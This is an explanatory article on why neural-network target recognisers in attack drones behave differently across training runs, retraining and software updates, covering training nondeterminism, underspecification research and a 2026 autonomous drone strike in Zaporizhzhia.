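# How Weapon Software Behaves Differently Across Training Runs, Retraining and Updates

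## How a trained model becomes part of a weapon

A growing number of drones and missiles carry a small computer that searches camera images for things to attack. The search software is usually a neural network, a long calculation that turns the brightness values of an image into scores for the objects in it. Those scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) used in the calculation's multiplications and additions. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by working through examples and correcting errors. A trained model is a network whose weights have been set this way.

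Training a model twice with the same procedure and examples usually produces two different sets of weights. The two versions may do equally well in tests but still give different answers on an unusual picture. Developers also replace models from time to time with new ones that have different weights, because enemy vehicles, camouflage and seasons change. A weapon can therefore start to act differently even when its airframe and explosive charge are unchanged.

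One weapon of this kind is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the drone's microcomputer runs a neural network that draws on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

### From footage to weights

To build a vehicle recogniser, developers usually start by having people go through footage frame by frame, draw a box around each vehicle and attach a label such as "tank" or "truck". Someone has to decide whether a burnt-out tank is still a tank, and whether a civilian pickup with a machine gun in the back counts as military. The trained model will reproduce those choices, but nobody will be able to identify them by reading its weights.

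Training then typically starts from random weights. The procedure feeds a handful of labelled images through the network, compares the scores with the labels and boils the mismatch down to one number, the loss L. Calculus gives the direction in which each weight w would have to move to make the loss smaller, and the procedure moves every weight a small step that way:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss grows as w grows, and η is a small number, say 0.001, that sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats with the next handful of images, for many thousands of rounds. One full execution is called a training run, and it produces one set of weights. The data, code and settings used in the run are called the training recipe. The recipe leaves some choices to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. The random seed is the number that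 fixes those choices in a given run.

A team often does several training runs and keeps one model. It chooses by scoring the candidates on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. Careful teams use a second such collection for the final scoring, because the best score among many candidates is partly luck. If the chosen model labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly, its score of 95 per cent is an average over the images the team happened to collect. The score gives very little information about how the model handles edge cases, which are inputs that are rare or absent in the training and test data but can occur in use, such as a tank under a home-made cage of steel mesh or a tractor towing a length of pipe.

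### From weights to a decision

Engineers have to convert the trained model to run on the drone, because the drone's computer has less memory and electrical power than the large graphics processors usually used for training. Those processors store each weight in 16 or 32 bits. Engineers commonly round each weight to one of 256 values, which takes only 8 bits, and rewrite the calculation for the drone's chip. Rounding changes the model's scores slightly. A truck that scored 0.61 before conversion may score 0.59 after it, and if the software discards everything below 0.60, the drone no longer detects the truck, so the converted model needs its own test.

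Developers install the model on the weapon's onboard computer alongside ordinary software: code that resizes the camera image, code that applies the cut-off, a tracker that follows an object from frame to frame, and the flight controls. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change once it is on board, so it doesn't learn from what the camera records. To make it recognise a new vehicle, the developers have to retrain it. Retraining means producing new weights by training again, from scratch or from the old weights, usually on revised data. An update is any change to the software or model of a weapon already in service, such as installing a retrained model, a new cut-off or a new tracker.

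How much an error in the scores matters depends on what decision they are used for. In a test flight that NPR watched outside Kyiv, a pilot picked out a car on a dirt road and waited for a red flash on his monitor, which showed that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone steered itself to the car. The onboard computer takes over for about the last 500 metres. If a new model recognised cars less well, the pilot might get no lock, but he would notice. When no person chooses the target, the same kind of error can determine what the drone hits. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out that the two kinds of drone can share an airframe, a camera and a computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person makes the final decision.

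A drone can lock onto the right target and still go wrong in the last seconds, and it is hard to tell from outside which part failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered off at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The video would look the same whether the recogniser scored the debris higher than the vehicle or the tracker slipped from the vehicle to the debris while the recogniser worked perfectly.

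### Repeating a calculation, repeating the training, replacing the model

People who ask whether a model behaves consistently may have any of three comparisons in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The simplest comparison is to run one frozen model twice on the same input. The results should match, apart from differences in the last digits if the chip adds the numbers in another order. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones are "just sort of calculators", and he is more or less right about repeatability. But a drone in flight never gets the same image twice, because the light and angle change, so two different outcomes over the same field don't prove that the model is random. Repeatability also means that if a model misclassifies a certain tractor as a tank, every drone carrying a copy will make the same error when given the same image.

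Two models trained from the same recipe can differ even when the data, code and settings are identical and only the random seed changes. If each model gets 500 of the 10,000 test images wrong, they may not be the same 500, and the models may behave differently on edge cases without any difference in their test scores. A manufacturer that trains again from an approved recipe has therefore not necessarily rebuilt the approved model, even though nobody has made a change that a reviewer could object to.

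Developers typically train a replacement model on additional footage. Any difference in behaviour between the old and new models then combines the effect of that footage with the difference a new seed would have made anyway, and comparing a single pair of models cannot separate the two. To measure the footage's effect, a team has to train several models with it and several without it.

The hard cases for people who approve weapon software are retrained models, replacement models, and changes to the software around a model, such as lowering a cut-off from 0.60 to 0.50 without changing the model's weights.

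### Why nobody can read the change

A recogniser might use a hand-written rule that marks an object as a vehicle if it is longer than 4 metres and at least 10 degrees warmer than the ground. If a programmer changes the 4 to a 3, a reviewer can find the altered line and work out its effect without running the program. Warm objects between 3 and 4 metres long, such as small cars, would now qualify. Every object that qualified before would still qualify, and this holds for anything the sensor could measure.

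New weights allow no such reasoning. If an engineer lays the old file beside the new one, most of the numbers may well differ, and in general no single one of them stands for length or heat. The developers may have added pictures of a new truck and got a model that recognises the new truck and has stopped recognising an old one. They will learn of it only if they run both models on pictures of the old truck. Researchers do have methods for tracing what some parts of a network respond to, but these do not turn two files of weights into a full list of the pictures on which the models will disagree. (Hand-written software is no paradise either. A program with thousands of interacting rules regularly surprises its own authors, though they can usually trace the surprise back to particular lines.)

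### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a drone that apparently picked its own target killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It was one of about six small Russian fixed-wing drones that flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, and it exploded near people sheltering there. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation based on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators.

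Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside drones of this type. Its storage was unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images that helped the drone stay on course. They also examined code that, by their account, showed which kinds of target the system could recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

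On this account, operators sent the drone to a place and left it to find a kind of object it had been trained to recognise. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, explained in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* that such a drone needs only a direction and a kind of object to look for, such as the first warehouse on the way, rather than a particular target.

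The claim that no pilot was steering at the end seems well supported, since a pilot could do little to steer a drone without an antenna or a radio signal. Reports from before the investigation are also consistent with it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) carried a warning from Beskrestnov three days before the strike. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) dates the first interceptions of this type, a new AI-equipped version of Russia's Molniya drone, to late June. However, all of these accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

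The target category is less certain. Hindustan Times names propane tanks as the most likely one, and The Insider says they were "reportedly" the trained target. *NYT*, Головне в Україні's Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, describes a system that could recognise various targets, including petrol stations. Accounts of the impact also differ. On the day of the strike, the head of the regional administration said the drone had hit the grounds of the station, according to Шподарева (2026), *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. Later accounts say it missed, and Hindustan Times reports that it struck the wall of an apartment building. If that is right, the recogniser may have identified the tanks correctly but the flight software failed to get the drone past the building.

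Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. Evidence from one drone applies to another only to the extent that both carried the same software. Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones around Zaporizhzhia since May, and developers tend to change software during tests.

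Even with a complete copy of the right module, an investigator would have to run the model to find out which pictures it takes for a propane tank, and whether they include a water boiler or a white van seen from above. The label in the code only names the category, and the weights determine which pictures the model puts in it. Any mistakes matter more as more drones are used, because all drones that carry the same model share them. Beskrestnov has since spoken of dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in the sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*.

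### The checks before use

Armed forces have several procedures for deciding whether a weapon is fit for use, and changing a model's weights raises problems for each of them. Testers run the weapon, or parts of it, on chosen inputs to find out how it behaves. In certification, a responsible authority formally confirms that a particular design meets stated requirements. Under configuration control, any change to an approved design must be proposed, assessed, authorised and recorded. In a legal review, a state assesses whether using the weapon would break international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry out this review.

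## Why the same training data can produce different models

Two training runs from the same recipe can produce different weights, partly because developers deliberately leave some choices to chance and partly because of how graphics processors do arithmetic.

### Where chance enters a training run

The first random choice is the initial weights. If every weight started at the same value, the units in a layer would all compute the same thing, receive the same correction and stay identical. Random values prevent this, and they also influence which unit ends up responding to wheels and which to shadows.

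The order of the data also affects the result, even though each pass through the training set (an epoch) uses every image. The training procedure usually shuffles the images before each epoch and adjusts the weights after each small batch. A batch with four tanks in it changes the weights differently from a batch of trucks, so the next batch starts from different weights.

Developers also alter images at random to get more variety from their footage. Each time an image comes up, the code may flip it, crop it or change its colours. One run may train on a tank with its gun barrel cropped off, while another run trains on the whole tank at the same point. Some training procedures add dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them.

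These four sources use a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns the random seed into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed normally gives the same sequence, so a developer can repeat all four. The fifth source, parallel arithmetic, has no seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that developers can only switch this variation off or leave it on.

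### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of leading digits and round off the rest. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or roughly seven decimal ones. Adding the numbers 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 3 in this format gives two different answers:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 3 = 3

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 3) = 0

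The bracket in the second line should equal −99,999,997, but the format can hold only multiples of 8 in that range. The computer therefore rounds to −100,000,000, and the 3 is lost.

Sums in training rarely go this badly wrong. Adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the result, and in one test by Summers and Dinneen the output of a single operation changed by 0.003 per cent. But every training step involves a huge number of these sums, because the correction to each weight adds up contributions from the handful of images used in that step.

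The order of addition varies because a graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units working at once. In some routines, each unit adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on tiny differences in timing. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. The software may time several routines for the same operation and pick the fastest, and those routines add in different orders. Spreading the work over four processors instead of two also changes how the sums are grouped.

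*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports an experiment that isolates the processor's effect on training. The researchers stored the shuffled and altered images in advance, so every run got the same images in the same order. On an ordinary processor, repeated runs produced models that agreed on every prediction. On a graphics processor, the weights diverged within 100 training steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant share of inputs.

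### How training amplifies a tiny difference

A rounding error in the tenth decimal place would be harmless if training damped it, but often training does the opposite. Each correction depends on the current weights, so two copies of a network with slightly different weights get slightly different corrections. For a single weight, if the copies differ by d before a step, they differ afterwards by about

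new d = d × (1 − η × c)

Here η is the step size from the training rule, and c is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which the slope ∂L/∂w changes with w. In a valley c is positive, and the copies move closer together if η is small. On a ridge c is negative and they move apart, as two balls on either side of a crest roll into different valleys. If η × c is −0.01, the gap grows by 1 per cent a step, and after 2,000 steps a gap of 0.0000000001 becomes about 0.04.

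Real networks are more complicated than this formula because millions of weights interact and the curvature keeps changing. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tracked the distance between pairs of diverging networks and did not find the steady exponential growth that the formula would give. The formula therefore explains how a gap can grow, but can't be used to predict how fast it will grow in a real network.

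### The one-bit experiment

Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness contributes to differences between models. They trained 14-layer image recognisers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For each source, they did 100 training runs, varying only that source. They compared the resulting models by their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers.

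Summers and Dinneen also looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last bit of one 32-bit weight in the first layer, a difference about the size of that between −0.0066514308 and −0.0066514313, and kept everything else in the run the same. After one epoch, the original and altered models had accuracies of 25.74 and 25.56 per cent, not necessarily in that order. After three epochs, the figures were 41.27 and 30.85 per cent. By the end of training, both models had reached about 90 per cent. They then did 100 such runs, each with a one-bit change to a randomly chosen weight.

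| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random image alterations | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Parallel arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The rows are almost identical because any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same amplification. A developer who fixes three of the four sources therefore gains almost nothing. These recognisers did not use dropout, but Summers and Dinneen found that in a small language model, dropout and similar random operations mattered almost as much as the initial weights.

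The effect depends on the model and the dataset. With a linear model, which has no hidden layers and whose loss has a single valley, a one-bit change left every test prediction the same. Adding one hidden layer brought the variation back. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, a one-bit change caused only about half as much disagreement as all the sources of variation together.

A replication in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and image alterations, with 4,000 runs for each comparison. After one epoch, varying only one of these sources produced 25 to 40 per cent less variation in accuracy than varying all three. By the end of training, this difference had disappeared. This is consistent with small differences growing during training until they reach a ceiling.

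### When in training a disturbance matters

Kwok and colleagues trained a network to a chosen point, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. They then finished training both copies with identical data order, image alterations and arithmetic, so any final difference had to come from that change. To compare the finished copies, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the mixture's loss rose above that of the copies, a rise they call a barrier. If there is no barrier, the copies have ended in the same low-loss region.

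In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, slightly changing a single weight at the start of training sent the copies into different valleys. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier between the copies.

Later studies found similar results. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), copies of a 110-layer image-recognition network that separated after a fairly short early period of training still ended in the same region. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that, for three small tasks, barriers are lower when the disturbance starts later.

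Summers and Dinneen seem to have found something different. They trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and introduced randomness only after that, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when training was random from the start. This may be partly because they allowed randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one small change and then removed all randomness. The studies also used different measures. Two networks in the same valley can still give different answers on individual images, as Kwok and colleagues note. A manufacturer that wants to reproduce the same recogniser therefore has to control the whole run, even if the first few minutes matter most.

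Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, applied nudges of about one part in 100,000 to a language model with 77 million weights during training. When they did this at step 2,000 of 5,000, the model's first choice for the next piece of text had changed in 35.7 per cent of cases 200 steps later. On a quiz about everyday physics, 28 of 200 answers changed while the score stayed at 56.0 per cent. The same nudge at step 4,000 changed none of the answers. With other seeds the sensitive period fell around step 1,500 or 3,500, so a developer can't rely on taking extra care at a fixed point. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, only about 2.3 per cent of first choices changed. These results come from short training runs on text, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to a tank recogniser.

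Many training procedures keep running averages of past corrections and use them to set the next one. Liu and colleagues found that disturbing these averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. This finding probably does carry over, so a team that resumes an interrupted run from the saved weights alone will end up with a different model.

Developers can make training less sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues lowered the barriers by raising the step size more gradually at the start, using larger batches of images, and making the network wider and shallower, but even a combination of these did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training. Less sensitive settings can also make training slower. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), nearly every starting point was sensitive to small changes at the step sizes that reached 90 per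 cent accuracy soonest.

Starting from a network already trained on other pictures helps more. Kwok and colleagues found such networks far more stable than randomly initialised ones, although for some language tasks, longer initial training made the later training less stable.

### Variation from hardware and software tools

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, compared the randomness developers choose with that which comes from their tools. They trained pairs of 50-layer networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they fixed every seed but left the processor and its software at their normal settings, the paired models disagreed on 14.68 per cent of test images. When they made the arithmetic repeatable and let the seeds vary, the models disagreed on 14.89 per cent. The tools mattered less in most of their other tests, but their effect was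 never negligible.

Of the graphics processors tested, the one with the most arithmetic units produced the largest differences between training runs. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that doing more work in parallel increases the variation. Models trained on Google's TPU, which does its calculations in a fixed sequence, did not vary in accuracy when the seeds were fixed.

Even the TPU was sensitive to the order of its inputs. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a single batch, so that each correction used every image. Shuffling the images then changed only the order of addition, but the ten networks they trained this way still made different predictions.

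### What deterministic training costs

Training is deterministic if repeating it on the same set-up gives exactly the same weights. Developers can usually make training deterministic by restricting the software to routines that add numbers in a fixed order, which rules out some of the fastest routines. Summers and Dinneen report that this reduced training speed by about 15 per cent with the library they used.

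Zhuang and colleagues found that the slowdown from deterministic mode depends heavily on the network and the chip. MobileNet, a compact network for phones, took 101 per cent of its normal processor time. Across ten common networks, the worst case was 211 per cent, on an older chip. A test network with unusually large filters took 746 per cent on that chip but only 196 per cent on a newer one. Recognisers for drones have to be small, so their slowdown may well be near the low end of this range.

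Making training repeatable now adds less time than it once did. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes small medical classifiers whose developers replaced only the operation that caused the variation. This added about 1 per cent to training time, against 20 to 30 per cent for the general deterministic setting in PyTorch, a widely used training library. The developers confirmed that the weights matched by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that in practice differ if any bit of the weights differs.

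Making training repeatable without slowing it down has been harder for large language models. According to *DASH* (2026), making one central step of their training deterministic can slow that step by up to 37.9 per cent, though better scheduling makes it up to 1.28 times faster than the earlier deterministic version. Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of only 2 per cent for NVIDIA's training software Megatron Core. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. Speed is a much weaker reason for accepting unrepeatable training than it was in 2021.

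Getting the same weights on different hardware remains more difficult. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reserves the word "reproducibility" for this stronger property and notes that a run can repeat exactly on one graphics processor and still give different results on another model of processor. PyTorch's guarantee covers one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. This is a limitation for a weapon that stays in service for decades, because the original processors may no longer be available when somebody wants to repeat the training.

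Rhyner and colleagues report that the *OPEN-1B* approach takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. Their own method checks whether a sum is exact, because the order of addition cannot change an exact sum, and recalculates it exactly if the check fails. Training a language model this way gave bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors, with an overhead of 11.8 to 60.5 per cent for larger inputs on the AMD chips. The demonstration lasted only 200 steps and used a special 4-bit number format, so the method is not yet ready for the maker of a drone recogniser to use.

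### What a fixed seed does

Training runs that use the same random seed can still produce different models. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* treats seeding a run and making it bit-for-bit deterministic as separate goals. A seed repeats the random choices but does not control the order in which numbers are added. To rebuild the same weights, a developer needs the same seed, data, code, software versions and hardware, as well as deterministic arithmetic.

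Even the random choices made in training can change with the hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that several types of graphics processor produced identical random numbers from the same seed for lists of up to 40,960 entries. At 40,961 entries, the numbers from an older processor differed from the rest. Changing the number of processors can also change which images are batched together. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a tool that keeps the batches identical when the number of processors changes, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

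When everything matches, engineers can repeat a failed run to find the fault, and an auditor can check whether a file of weights came from the stated recipe.

But choosing a seed still means choosing arbitrarily among models. There is no reason to expect seed 42 to distinguish tractors from tanks better than seed 43, and a team that always trains with 42 never learns how much its recogniser's behaviour depends on the seed.

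A fixed seed also does not keep an old and a new model alike once the data change. Adding one image to a collection of 100,000 will usually change the shuffle that the seed produces. Even if the developers preserved the old order, the extra image would alter the weights by far more than one bit, so Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that the two runs would diverge about as much as runs with different seeds.

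### Models that generate their own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns from both. A developer might train a flight controller this way in a simulator. Such training tends to vary more between runs than that of an ordinary recogniser, whose runs share the same labelled images. A slightly different weight can make the controller turn differently, which changes the views and scores it receives and therefore the data behind its next corrections. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports that training times for a program that learned the board game Go varied considerably even with a fixed seed.

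In language model training, one program often generates the text and another scores it, and the two round numbers slightly differently. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the two programs' results match bit for bit.

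## Where equally accurate models disagree

A developer trains a vehicle recogniser twice from the same recipe, and each model labels 95 per cent of the test images correctly. On images like those in the test, the two models could still disagree about 10 per cent of the time. On other kinds of images, the scores don't limit how often they disagree.

### How much two models can disagree

Call the models f and g. Their disagreement rate D is the share of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ g(x). Let a be the error rate of f and b the error rate of g. When both models label an image correctly, they agree on it. Every disagreement therefore involves at least one error, and D can't be larger than a + b. When exactly one model is wrong, they disagree. If f makes more errors than g, some of f's errors must fall on images that g gets right, and these make up at least a − b of the total. Together:

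|a − b| ≤ D ≤ a + b

Two models with 95 per cent accuracy on the same test can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent of the images. If the test has 10,000 images, each model mislabels 500. The models never disagree if they give the same wrong labels to the same 500 images, and they disagree on 1,000 images if their errors fall on entirely different ones.

In practice many pairs fall near the middle of this range. Keller Jordan gives a short proof in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, based on a 2021 result by Jiang and colleagues, that under one condition the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate. Take a recogniser that answers only "tank" or "no tank", and let q be the share of training runs that answer "tank" for a given image. The condition is that q matches reality, so that among the images that 30 per cent of runs call a tank, 30 per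 cent really show one. A randomly chosen run can be wrong by answering "tank" when there is none or "no tank" when there is one. The total probability of an error is

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

Two runs disagree if one answers "tank" and the other doesn't, and this also has probability 2q(1 − q).

Jordan's CIFAR-10 recipe reaches about 94 per cent accuracy, and pairs of networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent of the test images. Summers and Dinneen's networks were about 90 per cent accurate and disagreed on 10.7 per cent. In both cases, two networks disagreed about as often as each one erred. On this pattern, two recognisers with 95 per cent accuracy would give different answers on about one ordinary image in twenty. The pattern does not always hold. If runs tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because some test labels are wrong, they disagree less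 often than they err.

### A large difference in a small group

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 test images show snow-covered vehicles. One model labels 45 of them correctly (90 per cent) and the other labels 15 correctly (30 per cent). The two models make the same number of errors on the remaining 9,950 images, so their overall accuracy differs by 0.3 percentage points (30 images in 10,000).

A tester would compare this gap with the standard error of the difference, which is the typical gap that the luck of the test images produces between two equally good models. If the two models' errors are independent, it is

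√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points

The observed gap is about one standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. (Models tested on the same images usually share some errors, which makes the real standard error somewhat smaller, but 0.3 points would still be unremarkable.)

The bounds on D are very different for the snow images alone. With error rates of 10 and 70 per cent, the models must disagree on 60 to 80 per cent of them. In a winter when snow covers half the vehicles, the first model would label 92.5 per cent of all vehicles correctly and the second 62.5 per cent, assuming both stay at 95 per cent on the rest. A separate line for snow in the test report would make this difference obvious, but someone has to think of snow beforehand.

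### Underspecification

A training recipe is underspecified if its data and test score do not determine which of many differently behaving models it will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that underspecification is a key reason models fail in use after passing their tests.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with an epidemic. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/T, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and T is the number of days that person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.3 fits both β = 0.5 with T = 5 (0.5 − 0.2) and β = 0.4 with T = 10 (0.4 − 0.1). Early case counts cannot show which pair is right, but under the standard epidemic equations, 23 per cent of the population is infected at the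 peak in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A program that fits β and T to the early counts will return one pair or another depending on its starting guess. The paper shows two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

Equally accurate models can disagree far more when they are neural networks, because these often have many more weights than training images. If every tank in the footage has visible tracks and a visible gun barrel, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the tracks, and another a model that relies on the barrel. Both score well on similar footage, but when deep snow hides the tracks, the first model may miss tanks that the second detects.

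A flaw in the data that pushes every run towards the same mistake is a different problem from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved the score on such data, so any well-trained model would tend to use it. Training the model a second time would not reveal the flaw, because both versions would fail when the ink was missing. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the right features.

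### Stress tests on images and medical data

To detect underspecification, researchers train several models from one recipe, check that their ordinary test scores match, and then stress test them on inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. For a vehicle recogniser, they could score the snow images separately, collect footage with a different camera, or add artificial snow to a picture of a truck and check whether the label changes.

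D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all starting from weights already trained on 300 million images. Some of their stress tests used ImageNet test photographs with heavy artificial damage. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed in varied positions and settings.

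| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation (points) | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

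If the ResNet-50 scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart. BiT's larger size and additional training data made it much more accurate on damaged images, but its accuracy on images with altered contrast still varied about 20 times as much as its accuracy on ordinary images.

A model's ordinary score was a poor guide to its score on damaged images, and its score on one kind of damage was a poor guide to its score on another. A team that keeps the run with the best ordinary score therefore can't assume that run is also the best on blurred footage, or that a run that handles blur well will also handle poor contrast well.

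Models that score equally well on a stress test can still disagree on many individual images. The ResNet-50 models' accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet pairs of them disagreed on 50.9 per cent of its images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. For the BiT models, the disagreement rates were 25.3 per cent on ObjectNet and 9.4 per cent on the ordinary images.

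The medical experiments are closer to the problem of fitting a recogniser to a new sensor. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only random choices. The models' performance varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample does not fully explain the difference. The researchers examined two of the models in detail and found that their confidence scores were about equally reliable for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

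They also trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records and then shifted the recorded times of day. After the shift, two models that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times from each other. An early result suggests that developers can sometimes remove such a dependence without hurting performance, since a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

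Some of the variation in these experiments may be due to chance. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions varied more for some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues found that the small number of test images could explain most of the extra variation for one of those types, but probably not for another.

### One hundred language models

The widest spread comes from a language model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, which had already been trained on a large body of text, and trained it further 100 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

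On the ordinary test, the models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then gave them pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Many of the models had apparently learned to answer that one sentence implied the other whenever the two shared the same words. This shortcut works well enough on the ordinary examples that the test score didn't reveal it.

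The models that had learned the shortcut also differ from the others in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) found the two groups in separate valleys of the loss surface. Kwok and colleagues found that starting from an already trained network makes training more stable. Even so, runs that start this way evidently don't always learn the same rule.

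D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with a larger version of BERT. They trained five copies from scratch, then further trained each copy in 20 separate runs. The resulting 100 models again had nearly equal scores on the ordinary test but very different scores on the harder sentences. The seeds used in both stages affected the results, so a manufacturer that buys a ready-made network also inherits the effects of its supplier's seed.

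ResNet-50 and BERT are old networks, but researchers still find large effects of the seed in newer work. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a stricter property than accuracy: a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a given size will alter the model's answer. The share of images with this guarantee varied strongly with the seed. Models that did well on one set of handwritten digits also did well on a second set, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31.1 per cent. Choosing the best seed on one set therefore gave little assurance that it would do well on the other.

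*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging developers who compare one copy of an old model with one copy of a new one should count the variation between seeds as part of the uncertainty. The new model then needs a larger lead to be called better. This result comes from a simulation that used earlier estimates of the variation, so it shows the consequences of the effect but does not confirm the effect itself.

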